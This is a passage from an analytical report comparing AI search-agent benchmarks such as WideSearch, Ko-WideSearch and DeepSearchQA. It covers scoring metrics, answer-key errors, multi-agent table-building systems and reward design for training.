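The 98% figure doesn't cover mistakes in the answer keys, because the human experts also graded the answers against those keys. A wrong key is worse for an agent than an unreliable grader, because the agent can then succeed only if it happens to make the same mistake or the grader overlooks the difference.

If the agent, the grader and the key each independently err on one in 10,000 cells, the agent would produce a perfect table on the concert task 77% of the time, but the benchmark would record a success only about 45% of the time. Item-level F1 would fall by about 0.02 points. Errors in the grader and the key therefore have little effect on partial credit, but they can greatly lower an all-or-nothing score.

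*SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of why search agents fail, found both problems. Its annotators set aside failed runs in which the grader rejected an acceptable answer because of an alias, a unit, rounding or formatting. They also set aside runs where the question was ambiguous or the answer key was out of date.

Audits of other benchmarks show more clearly what can go wrong in answer keys. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapted questions from several benchmarks to a fixed collection of documents. AI agents checked each question and answer, and one of the researchers reviewed the results. The team kept 71 questions from DeepSearchQA, a benchmark whose questions often require complete lists. Of these, 31 needed no changes, six ended up with different answers, and 34 had the question reworded, narrowed or stripped of a condition. Six out of 71 isn't an error rate for DeepSearchQA,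 because the team kept only questions it could verify and made some changes just because its collection lacked the evidence.

One of these questions asked for basketball players drafted into the NBA in certain years, with birthdays in the first week of August, who had averaged more than 15 points per game "in a season". The answer key had three players. Sasha Vezenkov also qualified because of a season in the EuroLeague, so an agent that searched more thoroughly than the question's author would have failed. The team changed the wording to "in an NBA season". Another question asked for the distances to six exoplanets. The answer key put one of them at 520 light-years, but documents in the collection gave about 460, 500 or 650. Ko-WideSearch's 5% tolerance would accept only 500 of these three, so an agent could be marked wrong for a figure it had found in a source.

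*Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) checked the answer keys of a benchmark whose questions require sets of answers from Wikipedia. Some entries in the keys had no clear support in the evidence, and some correct answers were missing. The researchers sorted candidate answers into matches, non-matches and debatable cases, then removed the debatable ones from both the key and the submitted answers before scoring. This would be a good precaution for any all-or-nothing test, where a single debatable entry can decide the result.

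Lists are also hard to audit. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects the answer key of a long-document benchmark. The audit concentrated on questions that one system had answered confidently but got no credit for, which made it efficient at finding mistakes but did not measure how common they were across the benchmark. It covered count and list questions less thoroughly than other types. In about 95 of those questions, a capable system's answer differed from the key, but the auditors couldn't prove the key wrong, so they left it unchanged.

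For some tasks, nobody can be sure that the answer key is complete. *Table-as-Search* (2026) describes a set of search tasks for which an exhaustive key was infeasible to compile. Its researchers instead combined verified answers from commercial systems, their own agents and human experts, and planned to add to the key over time. Under whole-task scoring, an agent would fail for including a correct item that was missing from this key. The main scores they report for these tasks give partial credit.

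## WideSearch in 2026: what better models, more searching and more agents changed

In August 2026, OpenRouter tested four newer models on WideSearch: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each model, OpenRouter varied the search engine and the maximum number of search turns (1, 5 or 25), because its customers can choose both. A model could run several searches in one turn.

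These are the results with Perplexity's search engine. Each entry gives the item-level F1, followed by the whole-task success rate.

| Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8%, 13.0% | 81.4%, 18.0% | 84.0%, 21.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.1%, 11.0% | 80.0%, 18.0% | 83.4%, 22.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | not run | 72.1%, 17.3% | 77.1%, 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.8%, 10.0% | 67.8%, 13.1% | 68.2%, 20.2% |

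### More searching with the same model

More searching probably helps. OpenRouter tested 11 combinations of model and search engine with limits of one turn and 25 turns, and both item-level F1 and the success rate were higher with 25 turns in all 11. On average, F1 rose from 68.8% to 75.6%, and the success rate rose from 9.3% to 15.5%, which is about two-thirds more perfect tables. The difference for GPT-5.6 Sol alone could easily be chance, since it completed 13 of 100 tables with one turn and 21 with 25, with 95% confidence intervals of about 8% to 21% and 14% to 30%.

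More turns don't always lead to more completed tables. When GPT-5.6 Sol used OpenAI's own search engine, going from 5 to 25 turns raised its item-level F1 from 78.4% to 81.8%, but the number of tables it completed fell from 17 to 16.

The choice of search engine mattered about as much as the number of turns. With 25 turns, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 21.0% of tables using Perplexity and 11.6% using Exa. It scored slightly higher on both measures with one turn of Perplexity than with 25 turns of Exa, and each task cost 26 cents instead of 86.

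Surprisingly, all four models completed between 20% and 22% of the tables (last column), although their item-level F1 scores differed by up to 16 points. Claude Opus 5 doubled its success rate between 1 and 25 turns, while its item-level F1 rose by only 2.4 points. The four models' success rates may be similar because they all complete roughly the same twenty easy tables. Counting the tasks that all four completed would test this.

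There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers. Eight of the ten highest-scoring setups covered only 100 of the 200 tasks. OpenRouter's page doesn't list which 100, which matters because agents in 2025 completed far more of the English tables than the Chinese ones. The models saw only excerpts from search results and couldn't open pages or run code, so a full research agent might do better. OpenRouter also sells access to the models, which gives it a commercial interest, though it publishes the results as an open dataset.

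The questions are also public, so newer models may have seen the answers in training. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an item-level F1 of 79.8% after one turn of reading excerpts, which suggests that it already knew many of the facts. OpenRouter points out that comparisons between search setups are still fair when they use the same model, because its prior knowledge is the same in each. But that reasoning doesn't apply to comparisons between models, or between 2026 and 2025 results.

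Even so, the models have clearly improved. OpenAI's o3 completed 4.5% of tables in 2025 when it could open web pages, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 13% with one turn of searching and no access to pages. Memory or an easier set of tasks may explain some of that gain, but probably not all of it.

### Systems that keep the table outside the model

Other teams used cheaper or older models and changed how agents divide the work. A single agent has to track which rows it has found, which cells are still empty and where it has already looked, all within one growing record of its searches. Three systems from 2026 store this information in a separate structure.

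*A-MapReduce* borrows its method from MapReduce, a way of splitting large computations among many machines:

1. A manager agent searches for the members of the set and lists them, with whatever it already knows about each.
2. It writes a template for the search instructions, with blanks for the details of each member, and the program fills in the blanks to make one small task per member.
3. The manager groups these tasks into batches, and search agents work on the batches in parallel.
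4. The manager merges their results, checks them against the requested columns, and sends out a repair round if anything is missing.

The system also saves hints from earlier tasks about how to divide the work. One task asked for the ten richest people on the Forbes list in each year from 2019 to 2024. Without hints, the manager used 60 search agents, one for each row. With hints, it used six, one for each year, which makes sense because one page can cover all ten people. Item-level F1 rose from 76% to 79%, and time fell from 39 minutes to 32. But row-level F1 was only 58%, so many of the 60 rows were still wrong.

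Over the whole benchmark, A-MapReduce had an item-level F1 of 67.8% and a success rate of 7.5% using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Flash-Searcher, an earlier system, had 55.0% and 6.4% with the same model. A-MapReduce scored almost 13 points higher on item-level F1 and produced about nine more perfect tables in 800 attempts.

*Table-as-Search* keeps the unfinished table in a database that all its agents can use. A planner first turns the request into columns. If the table has too few rows, the planner sends agents to look for more, each with a different search strategy. Once there are enough rows, it assigns an agent to each incomplete one. The empty cells show what work remains, so the planner doesn't have to track it separately. When the table is full or time runs out, the planner exports it.

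With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the database raised item-level F1 to 60.5%, from 56.6% for a plain multi-agent setup. Membership F1 rose more, from 68.0% to 74.7%, so the database mainly helped the agents find the right members. The success rate rose from 3.2% to 3.5%, or about two more perfect tables in 800 attempts.

*Table-as-Search* also tested a weaker model in one role at a time on 50 of the tasks. Replacing the planner's model with a much smaller one lowered membership F1 by 24.8 points. Doing the same to the searching agents lowered membership F1 by only 3.3 points, but lowered row-level F1 by 21.6. A good planner can apparently find most of the set even with weak searching agents, but those agents get fewer whole rows right.

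### Web2BigTable's 38.5%

Huang and colleagues' system, Web2BigTable, has a far higher success rate than either of these. Its main agent, which runs on GPT-5 mini, splits a task into parts of 10 to 20 items. Up to ten workers, which run on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then search in parallel. They share a document with a checklist, formatting rules and a space for each worker's results. Each worker can read the whole document but write only in its own space, so it can reuse a good source that another worker found or notice a gap. The main agent checks the number of rows and the columns before combining the results.

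The biggest difference is how the main agent learns to split tasks. Before the test, Huang and colleagues ran the system on 20 practice tasks with answer keys. After each one, the program compared the finished table with the key and reported which kinds of rows were missing and which columns were inaccurate. A language model turned these reports into written instructions for later tasks, while the underlying models stayed the same.

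The Taylor Swift task shows the effect of the instructions. Without them, the main agent divided the concerts by year, and one worker got everything from 2019 to 2023, including much of the Eras Tour. The system found 234 rows. With the instructions, the main agent divided the concerts by tour, split the Eras Tour by region, and assigned one worker to look for gaps. The system submitted 556 rows and had a row-level F1 of 93.8%. It still failed the task as a whole, because Huang and colleagues count 534 rows in the key, so at least 22 of the submitted rows must be extra.

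The last column below removes the perfect tables from each average, as in the earlier comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

| System | Item-level F1 | Row-level F1 | Whole-task success rate | Average item-level F1 of failed tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multi-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.6% | 33.7% | 3.2% | 55.2% |
| *Table-as-Search*, Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.5% | 36.7% | 3.5% | 59.1% |
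| Flash-Searcher, GPT-5 mini | 55.0% | 34.4% | 6.4% | 51.9% |
| *A-MapReduce*, GPT-5 mini | 67.8% | 45.2% | 7.5% | 65.2% |
| Web2BigTable without learned instructions | 62.9% | 45.2% | 7.0% | 60.1% |
| Web2BigTable | 80.1% | 63.5% | 38.5% | 67.7% |

Web2BigTable has a lower item-level F1 than GPT-5.6 Sol with 25 turns (80.1% against 84.0%) but completes almost twice as many tables. Its F1 is lower because its failed tables are worse than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and only slightly better than A-MapReduce's. The system seems to get many tables completely right and do fairly ordinary work on the rest.

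Nearly all of this success depends on the learned instructions, and the practice tasks were benchmark tasks with changes such as a different time range or number of items. Huang and colleagues made these changes to avoid overlap and kept specific names out of the instructions. Direct overlap with 20 tasks also couldn't explain the whole gain, equivalent to 63 more completed tasks out of 200. But the practice tasks could still have taught the system what WideSearch answer keys tend to look like, which helps a lot under all-or-nothing scoring. Practising on a different benchmark and then testing on WideSearch would show how much of the gain carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

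The best-of-four result is also odd, because Web2BigTable's success rate rises only from 38.5% to 40.0%, while o3's multi-agent rate rose from 5.1% to 9.5%. If the 40.0% counts tasks completed at least once, as o3's 9.5% does, then Web2BigTable succeeded in 308 of 320 attempts at 80 tasks and in none of 480 attempts at the other 120. Few agents are that consistent. The figure might instead be the success rate of the best of four complete runs, which would be much less surprising.

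Some numbers in the Taylor Swift example can't be right under the usual definition of F1. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini, working alone, returned 81 rows and had an item-level F1 of 71.3%. Even if all 81 rows were perfect, its F1 would be

$$\frac{2 \times 81}{81 + 534} \approx 26.3\%$$

Perhaps they calculated that score only over the rows the agent returned. The mistake doesn't directly affect the 38.5%, but it is a reason to want an independent run before relying on that figure.

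### When the members are hard to find

DeepWideSearch, a benchmark from 2025, makes the start of the task harder by requiring the agent to work out what a question is about from indirect clues before it can collect a table of facts. *A-MapReduce* reports scores for many systems on this benchmark. Its own system scored highest, with an item-level F1 of 42.1% and a success rate of 4.4%, compared with 21.7% and 0.3% for GPT-5 working alone.

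A-MapReduce identified the central entity in 79.1% of attempts. Misidentifying it can ruin the whole table, but such mistakes explain only part of the drop from its WideSearch score of 67.8%. Even if every table about the wrong entity scored zero, the others would average only 53%. The agents must also have had more trouble finding the members or their facts after identifying the right entity.

### Training on partial credit

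The systems above use off-the-shelf models. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WIDESEEK-R1*, trained a model specifically for collecting tables. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small, four-billion-parameter model, and used it for both a lead agent and its helpers. The lead agent can't search, so it writes subtasks for up to ten helpers at a time, waits for their findings, and then starts another round or writes the final table.

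The team used Gemini 3 Pro to make 20,000 practice tasks with answer keys, typically with about 30 rows and six columns. Half of the training consisted of these tasks and half of ordinary search questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task several times and training makes the choices from its better attempts more likely. For a table task, the reward for an attempt was

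$$R = \text{item-level F1} + 0.1 + 0.05\,b - \ell$$

where the 0.1 is for a readable table, *b* is 1 if the agents used a browsing tool and 0 otherwise, and ℓ is a penalty of up to 0.1 for a very long response. An unreadable table earned zero. The reward therefore gives partial credit, with no bonus for a perfect table.

What the model learns from an attempt depends on how it compares with the other attempts at the same task:

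$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every agent in an attempt gets the same value, so a helper that did good work also gets a low value if the lead agent got the table wrong.

Suppose four attempts have item-level F1 scores of 30%, 40%, 40% and 50%, and are otherwise equal. Their values of *A* are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so the model learns from the difference between the best and the worst. An all-or-nothing reward would give all four zero, leaving the model nothing to learn from. If each attempt had a 0.4% chance of being perfect, about 3% of groups of eight would contain a perfect table. In practice the share would probably be lower, because perfect tables cluster in a few easy tasks.

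In *WideSeek*, a separate project despite the similar name, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and trained variants on a new benchmark with 720 test tasks. Eight of the ten, including GPT-5.2, produced no perfect tables in four attempts at each task. The other two completed one task each. Under an all-or-nothing reward, almost every group of attempts would have scored all zeros and provided no training signal. This team, too, trained on item-level F1, minus a penalty for errors such as invalid tool calls.

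Errors in answer keys also do less harm when models get partial credit. To check their practice tasks, Xu and colleagues had Gemini answer each one twice and dropped the task if the two answers agreed on less than 90% of cells. The remaining keys could still contain many mistakes. If just 1% of cells were wrong, independently of one another, only 16% of keys with 180 cells would have no errors. With all-or-nothing scoring, a correct table would get no reward on the other 84% of tasks that size.

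Partial credit can encourage guessing. Adding a cell to a table raises the expected F1 whenever the cell's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 40%, a guess is worth adding if it has more than a 20% chance of being right. A model trained on F1 may learn to pad its tables with doubtful rows, which someone then has to check.

It also puts little emphasis on fixing the last few mistakes. In a group with scores of 100%, 99%, 99% and 30%, the perfect table gets an *A* of 0.60 and the two nearly perfect ones get 0.57, so the model hardly learns to prefer the perfect table. The problem disappears if all the attempts are nearly perfect. With scores of 100%, 99%, 99% and 99%, the perfect table gets 1.7 and the others get −0.6, exactly as they would with an all-or-nothing reward. It would therefore make sense to start with partial credit and add a bonus for complete rows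 or tables once the model sometimes produces them, though neither team reports trying this.

With the multi-agent setup unchanged, training raised the item-level F1 of Xu and colleagues' model on WideSearch from 31.2% to 40.0%, close to the 41.3% of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 working alone. Row-level F1 rose from 8.4% to 15.3%. But the success rate rose only from zero to 0.4%, or about three perfect tables in 800 attempts. A model this small may be too inaccurate to produce many perfect tables whatever reward it is trained with, so the low success rate doesn't show that partial credit was the wrong choice.

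*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot AI trained only the coordinating agent and left its helpers unchanged, which avoided some of the difficulty of sharing one reward among many agents. Compared with a single agent, the coordinator and its helpers raised item-level F1 on wide searches from 72.8% to 79.0% and were up to 4.5 times as fast.

### Results since September 2026

The latest published success rates for WideSearch appear to be for the four models that OpenRouter tested in August. Its snapshot of 21 November covers the same four. Three papers from October use the benchmark but report item-level F1. *TrajLong* (2026), on training data for agents, states that it uses this score instead of exact-match accuracy. *Web$hell* (2026) tests a new way for agents to use the web, and *FALCA* (2026) trains search agents and tests them on the 100 English tasks.

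Item-level F1 is a sensible choice for comparing small models that almost never complete a table, but it is now reported alone for stronger models too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* model card gives an item-level F1 of 80.8% on WideSearch, up from 72.7% for Kimi K2.5, and lists no success rate. In the 2026 results above, systems with an item-level F1 between 80% and 84% completed from 16.0% to 38.5% of their tables, so we can infer little from the new score about how many tables Kimi K2.6 would complete.

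## Ko-WideSearch: why wide tables fail more than long ones

*Ko-WideSearch*, the Korean benchmark that Minbyul Jeong of the AI company Upstage released in June 2026, separately scores finding the members of a set and filling in the facts about them. It has 228 tables with 4,262 rows and 14,560 cells, not counting the columns that identify each row. The average table has 19 rows and 64 such cells, so the tasks are much smaller than WideSearch's.

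One of the harder tasks is to list the winner in each of Korea's 17 provinces and metropolitan cities in the 2018 and 2022 local elections, with the winner's party, age and vote share, and the turnout. Each province appears twice, so identifying a row takes two columns, province and election. The finished table has 34 rows and seven columns.

Jeong controls difficulty through the number of columns and whether the key has one part or two. The 116 easy tables have two to four columns and one-part keys. The 67 medium tables have either more columns or a two-part key, and the 45 hard tables have both.

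Similar score names mean different things in different papers. Jeong's "Item-F1" is membership F1, not the item-level F1 used for WideSearch. Jeong's "Column-F1" measures how many of the remaining facts are right in the rows the agent found. In *DeepWideSearch* (2025), however, "Column-F1" measures how well the agent identified the members, so it is closer to Jeong's "Item-F1".

### Most of the members, few of the tables

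Jeong tested twenty systems with the same search tools. Each had one attempt per table and up to thirty rounds of tool use. These are the results for seven of them:

| System | Readable tables | Membership F1 | Cells right in matched rows | Row-level F1 | Whole-task success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 92.8% | 74.3% | 53.7% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.6% | 94.1% | 75.5% | 52.9% | 16.2% |
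| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 94.6% | 75.6% | 51.6% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.3% | 80.4% | 63.9% | 45.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.2% | 82.3% | 55.9% | 33.3% | 5.7% |
| Solar-Open-2-preview | 62.7% | 44.0% | 33.3% | 24.4% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 38.6% | 32.4% | 22.2% | 16.2% | 4.0% |

GPT-5.5 found nearly all the members but completed only 44 of the 228 tables. Its average row-level F1 on the other 184 was 42.6%, so a typical failed table was far from perfect.

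For ten of the systems, Jeong also sorted the tasks by the first thing that went wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 got the set wrong on 18% of tasks, found the right set but got at least one cell wrong on 66%, and solved the remaining 16%. Weaker systems got the set wrong more often. GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-Chat did so on about half of the tasks.

The 66% includes some tables with missing members, because Jeong counts a set as found if membership F1 is at least 90%. An agent could leave out six of the 34 election results and still pass. Many of the tables with the wrong set probably had wrong cells too, so finding the right set wouldn't have been enough to make all of them correct.

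Finding the set is also easier here by design. The program that wrote the tasks had to choose sets with an official, complete list, usually of 8 to 40 members. This rules out sets like the job seeker's vacancies, which nobody lists in full. The program then rejected any task for which a second agent found a substantially different set. In WideSearch, agents' tables tended to have too few entries. Jeong's results don't contradict that, but they show that agents still get many of the facts wrong when the set is short and well documented.

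A model can find every row of a table and still fail to fill in the other columns. The project page for *Ko-WideSearch* shows an example in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro was to list Korea's eight metropolitan cities with their populations and mayors. Its table includes all eight cities, but every population is blank and six of the mayors are blank or wrong. Its membership F1 is 100%, but its row-level F1 is zero.

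### Wider tables have worse rows

The number of rows made little difference to row-level F1. Averaged over all twenty systems, it was 35.4% for tables with 8 to 15 rows, 31.2% for those with 16 to 30, and 35.0% for longer ones. Difficulty mattered much more, with F1 falling from 43.5% on easy tables to 30.2% on medium and 23.4% on hard ones.

Part of that fall comes from how many web pages the agent needs. For 27 of the tables, one page contains everything, and the other 201 require several pages. Row-level F1 averaged 60.4% on the first group and 32.3% on the second, but Jeong points out that all 27 single-page tables are easy ones, so the comparison mixes two effects. We can separate them by subtracting the single-page tables from the averages for the easy group:

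| Tables | Number | Columns | Membership F1 | Cells right in matched rows | Row-level F1 | Whole-task success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, one page | 27 | 2–4 | 86.9% | 68.7% | 60.4% | 25.0% |
| Easy, several pages | 89 | 2–4 | 77.0% | 52.9% | 38.4% | 7.1% |
| Medium | 67 | 3–8 | 72.2% | 51.3% | 30.2% | 9.1% |
| Hard | 45 | 5–8 | 73.1% | 51.0% | 23.4% | 6.4% |

Tables seem much harder to complete when they need several pages. Among easy tables, agents completed a quarter of those that needed one page and 7% of those that needed more. Some of this gap may be because the single-page tables are simpler in other ways, such as having fewer columns.

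The last three lines show the effect of width more clearly. The share of correct cells barely changes, so individual facts were about as easy to get in wide tables as in narrow ones. But a typical hard row has five facts to fill in, compared with two in a typical easy row, so there are more chances to make a mistake and fewer rows come out entirely right.

Still, row-level F1 fell much less than it would have if errors were independent. At 52.9% accuracy, 28% of two-fact rows would be fully correct, and at 51.0% accuracy, 3.5% of five-fact rows would be. The actual scores were 38.4% and 23.4%, even though missing and extra rows also lowered them. Mistakes must therefore have clustered in some rows or tables, partly because an unreadable answer gets zero for everything.

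Excluding single-page tables, width had no clear effect on whole-task success (7.1%, 9.1% and 6.4%), so the evidence that wide tables fail more comes from row-level results. The tables' topics may have hidden some of the effect on whole-task success, because 30 of the 45 hard tables are about sports seasons, which tend to have thorough records online.

Jeong's results also don't separate the effect of extra columns from that of two-part keys. The hard tables have both, and the averages for the medium tables combine wide lists with narrow grids. Membership F1 was about the same for medium and hard tables, although the share of tables with two-part keys rose from 30% to 100%. This suggests that two-part keys didn't make members much harder to find, and that the extra columns caused most of the fall in row-level F1.

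If width is the problem, breaking a wide table into smaller ones might help. *SearchOS-V1* tests agents with a single table and with several linked tables. The linked tables raised item-level F1 from 47.9% to 58.3% and row-level F1 from 29.2% to 34.2%. Using the answer key to choose the better layout for each task would have raised row-level F1 to 41.2%, so a single table was still better for some tasks.

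### What the flat result says about length

Row-level F1 is an average over rows, so adding more rows of the same quality leaves it unchanged. Small errors can therefore add up over long tables even though the row-level scores are flat. Suppose an agent has an independent 90% chance of getting each row right. Its row-level F1 will be about 90% on tables of both 10 and 40 rows, but its chance of a perfect table falls from 35% with 10 rows to 1.5% with 40.

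Jeong gives only row-level F1 for each range of table lengths, not the whole-task success rate, so we can't tell whether longer tables were harder to complete. The flat F1 scores suggest that agents weren't losing track as tables grew, since that would have lowered the quality of their rows. But the tables had only 8 to 46 rows, and Jeong notes that the longest ones are often sports seasons, so the result can't be extended to a list of 533 concerts.

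*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) found a large effect of length on a different task. Hoang tested an assistant that helps people book flights with loyalty points. The model already had a table of flights and had to write out only those leaving in the afternoon. Hoang used the first 5 to 100 rows of the same six tables, so that only the length changed, and counted an answer as correct only if it had the right number of flights and every detail right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83% of answers right with five rows and 6% with 100.

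The errors weren't scattered at random, although a constant, independent risk for each row would give a similar success rate at 100 rows. If that risk produced 83% success at five rows, it would produce about 2% at 100, and the observed 6% was one correct answer out of 18. In a related test, however, 96 of the 99 failed answers contained essentially accurate flight details but the wrong selection of flights. In one case, the model listed 55 of 74 flights and omitted the rest without saying so.

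The experiment tested filtering without searching and used older models, and Hoang works for the company that runs the assistant. Better models also handled longer tables, with Gemini 2.5 Pro still getting half its answers right at 198 rows. Still, the experiment shows that length alone can cause failures when a model has to write out every row. When the model only specified the filter and ordinary software selected the rows, all 93 answers were right.

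### Wrong facts and different wordings

To see which kinds of cells fail most, Jeong reran three of the systems and scored each column separately. Agents got 58% of dates right, 56% of names, 55% of numbers, 51% of entries chosen from a fixed set of options, and 49% of free-text entries. Jeong concludes that the hard part is finding the right value, since the scoring program already allows for differences in format.

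The differences between types are small, though, and some of the gap could come from the grading, because the program is more lenient with dates and numbers than with free text, which has to pass fixed matching rules.

GPT-5.5's table for one season of the dating series *I am SOLO* shows how this can happen. The model found all twelve cast members, but seven rows failed. It gave the number of children where the answer key had "yes" for whether someone had children, and it wrote "Seoul" where the key had "Seoul, Korea", though most readers would accept both answers.

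Jeong therefore had a language model recheck the names, places and free-text entries that had been rejected, and accept those that meant the same thing as the key. This raised row-level F1 by 0.8 to 4.9 points in the nine systems for which Jeong reports the change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained the most, from 45.0% to 49.9%, which is still 30 points below its membership F1. Of the entries the model still rejected, 328 gave the wrong region or district and 269 gave the wrong person or thing. So most of the gap between membership F1 and row-level F1 comes from real mistakes, at least for these nine systems.

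None of the nine is a GPT or Claude model, so the strongest systems might gain more. The reviewing model accepted 35% of GPT-5.5's rejected entries, compared with 9% for the weaker K-EXAONE-236B. It reviewed only rejected entries, so it couldn't catch wrong entries that the scoring program had accepted. Recalculating the whole-task success rate would be a more useful check for our purposes.

### More searching and more money

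The two systems that searched most had some of the lowest scores. Qwen3.6-35B averaged 66 tool calls per table and Solar-Open-2-preview averaged 57, while GPT-5.5 averaged 33 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 26. Jeong takes this as evidence that more searching doesn't produce more complete tables.

I don't think comparing the models can show whether more searching improves scores, because they differ in so many other ways, and heavy searching may just be a sign that an agent is struggling. Qwen3.6-35B returned no readable table on 140 of the 228 tasks, in one case after 947 tool calls, and more searching would not have fixed that. OpenRouter's WideSearch tests are better evidence because they gave the same model more turns, and scores generally rose.

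GPT-5.5 scored 53.7% on row-level F1 at about $0.87 per table, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.0% at about $0.23. By these figures, GPT-5.5 costs just under four times as much, although Jeong describes the extra nine points as costing roughly ten times more. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $4.50 per perfect table for GPT-5.5 and $1.90 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Ranking by rows when whole tables matter

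Jeong calls whole-table success the outcome that matters, but ranks the systems by row-level F1. One reason is that success rates are too low to separate the systems well. The rates range from 2.6% to 19.3%, with half the systems below 10%, whereas row-level F1 ranges from 15.9% to 53.7%. With 228 tables, the difference between GPT-5.5's 44 perfect tables and Claude Opus 4.7's 36 could easily be chance.

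The other reason is that an agent can get a respectable success rate by completing a few small, easy tables and doing badly on the rest. Jeong gives the example of Solar-Open-2-preview, which completed 22 tables while GPT-5.4-mini completed 13, even though Solar's row-level F1 was lower (24.4% against 33.3%).

Unreadable answers could explain this reversal even without any difference in table size. Solar-Open-2-preview often wrote its findings as prose, and 37% of its answers scored zero because they contained no readable table. Without unreadable answers, its average row-level F1 is 38.9%, compared with 33.9% for GPT-5.4-mini, so it scores higher on both measures.

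That adjustment may overstate Solar-Open-2-preview's performance, because an agent is more likely to produce a readable table when the task is easy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's results suggest how large this effect might be. In the earlier results on the *Ko-WideSearch* project page, only 33% of its answers were readable, and those averaged about 60% on row-level F1. In the later paper, 99% were readable, and they averaged 46%. Its overall score rose from 19.7% to 45.9%, more than the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini.

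I agree with Jeong that row-level F1 is better for ranking systems that rarely complete a table. However, Jeong is wrong to write that it credits every correct cell, because a row with four correct facts and one mistake gets no credit. The score therefore depends heavily on how many columns the tables have. The case for using row-level F1 also weakens as success rates rise. On WideSearch, for example, item-level F1 would rank Web2BigTable below GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Web2BigTable has a far higher success rate.

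### How reliable the answer key is

Human annotators made WideSearch's answer keys, but Jeong used AI agents to build and check Ko-WideSearch's. The checks allowed a lot of disagreement. A second agent's list of members had to match the first with an F1 of at least 70%, so on the election task it could have found just 19 of the 34 rows and still passed. Another pass rechecked the facts and dropped a column only if fewer than 60% of its cells agreed. The second agent may often have been the one that was wrong, but these thresholds could let many errors through.

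A native speaker checked a sample of the tables, but Jeong doesn't report an error rate. If 1% of the cells in the answer keys were wrong, independently, about 53% of average-sized tables would have a fully correct key. GPT-5.5's true success rate could therefore be well above 19.3%, while its row-level F1 would change much less.

The results also come from one researcher's setup, with one attempt per table, and they varied between runs. GPT-5.5 had a row-level F1 of 53.7% in the main results, but when Jeong ran it again for the analysis of cell types, at most 37% of its rows were right, with membership precision and recall of 85% and 86%. Jeong works for Upstage, which makes one of the systems tested, a preview of *Solar Open 2*. That system scored near the bottom, so there is no sign that the benchmark is biased towards it.

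## DeepSearchQA: shorter lists, a smaller gap, and the problem of when to stop

WideSearch and Ko-WideSearch require tables as answers, while DeepSearchQA, which Google released in December 2025, requires single facts or plain lists. Agents get far more answers completely right on DeepSearchQA than on the other two. It has 900 handwritten questions across 17 fields (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026, *DeepSearchQA*). One asks for every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023.

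Many of the questions have several steps that depend on one another. In one example, someone who wants to move asks for cities with an average house price below £200,000. The agent must narrow these to the five English cities with the most green space, then to the three with the highest employment, and then drop any with a clean air zone. A mistake at the first step can change which cities reach the last step.

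To check the answer keys, three reviewers tried to answer each question without seeing the original answer. The team then compared the answers, settled disagreements and removed ambiguous questions.

### Four possible outcomes

A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each item in the answer key as found or missing and lists any answers that aren't in the key. Each response then falls into one of four categories:

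- **Fully correct:** it has every item in the key and nothing else.
- **Correct with extra answers:** it has every item in the key and at least one wrong one.
- **Partly correct:** it has some of the items but not all, with or without wrong ones.
- **Fully incorrect:** it has none of the items.

The fully correct rate is therefore the whole-task success rate. A response to a single-answer question can't be partly correct, and Gupta and colleagues count it as a failure if it names two candidates, such as "Canberra or Sydney".

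These are some of the first results. The partly correct column is what remains after subtracting the other three categories from 100%.

| System | Fully correct | Correct with extras | Partly correct | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 14.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 6.6% | 14.1% | 19.9% | 73.2% |
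| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 9.9% | 20.8% | 12.8% | 76.9% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 11.7% | 23.9% | 20.1% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9% | 5.9% | 22.9% | 45.3% | 43.0% |

The top two systems are too close to separate, since the 95% confidence intervals for their success rates extend about three points either way. The Gemini agent may not be ahead, because its percentages fit 571 fully correct answers out of 864, and Gupta and colleagues don't explain what happened to the other 36 questions. GPT-5 Pro's percentages fit 586 out of 899. If the Gemini agent failed all 36, its success rate would be 63.4% and its F1 78.6%, both slightly below GPT-5 Pro's.

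GPT-5 had slightly more fully correct answers than Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but it also had more that were entirely wrong, so its F1 was lower.

### Why the gap is smaller than on WideSearch

The Gemini agent's F1 is 16 points above its success rate. On WideSearch, the same gap was 63 points for GPT-5.6 Sol with 25 search turns.

Fully correct answers add the same amount to both averages, and fully incorrect ones add nothing to either. The gap therefore comes entirely from the two categories in between:

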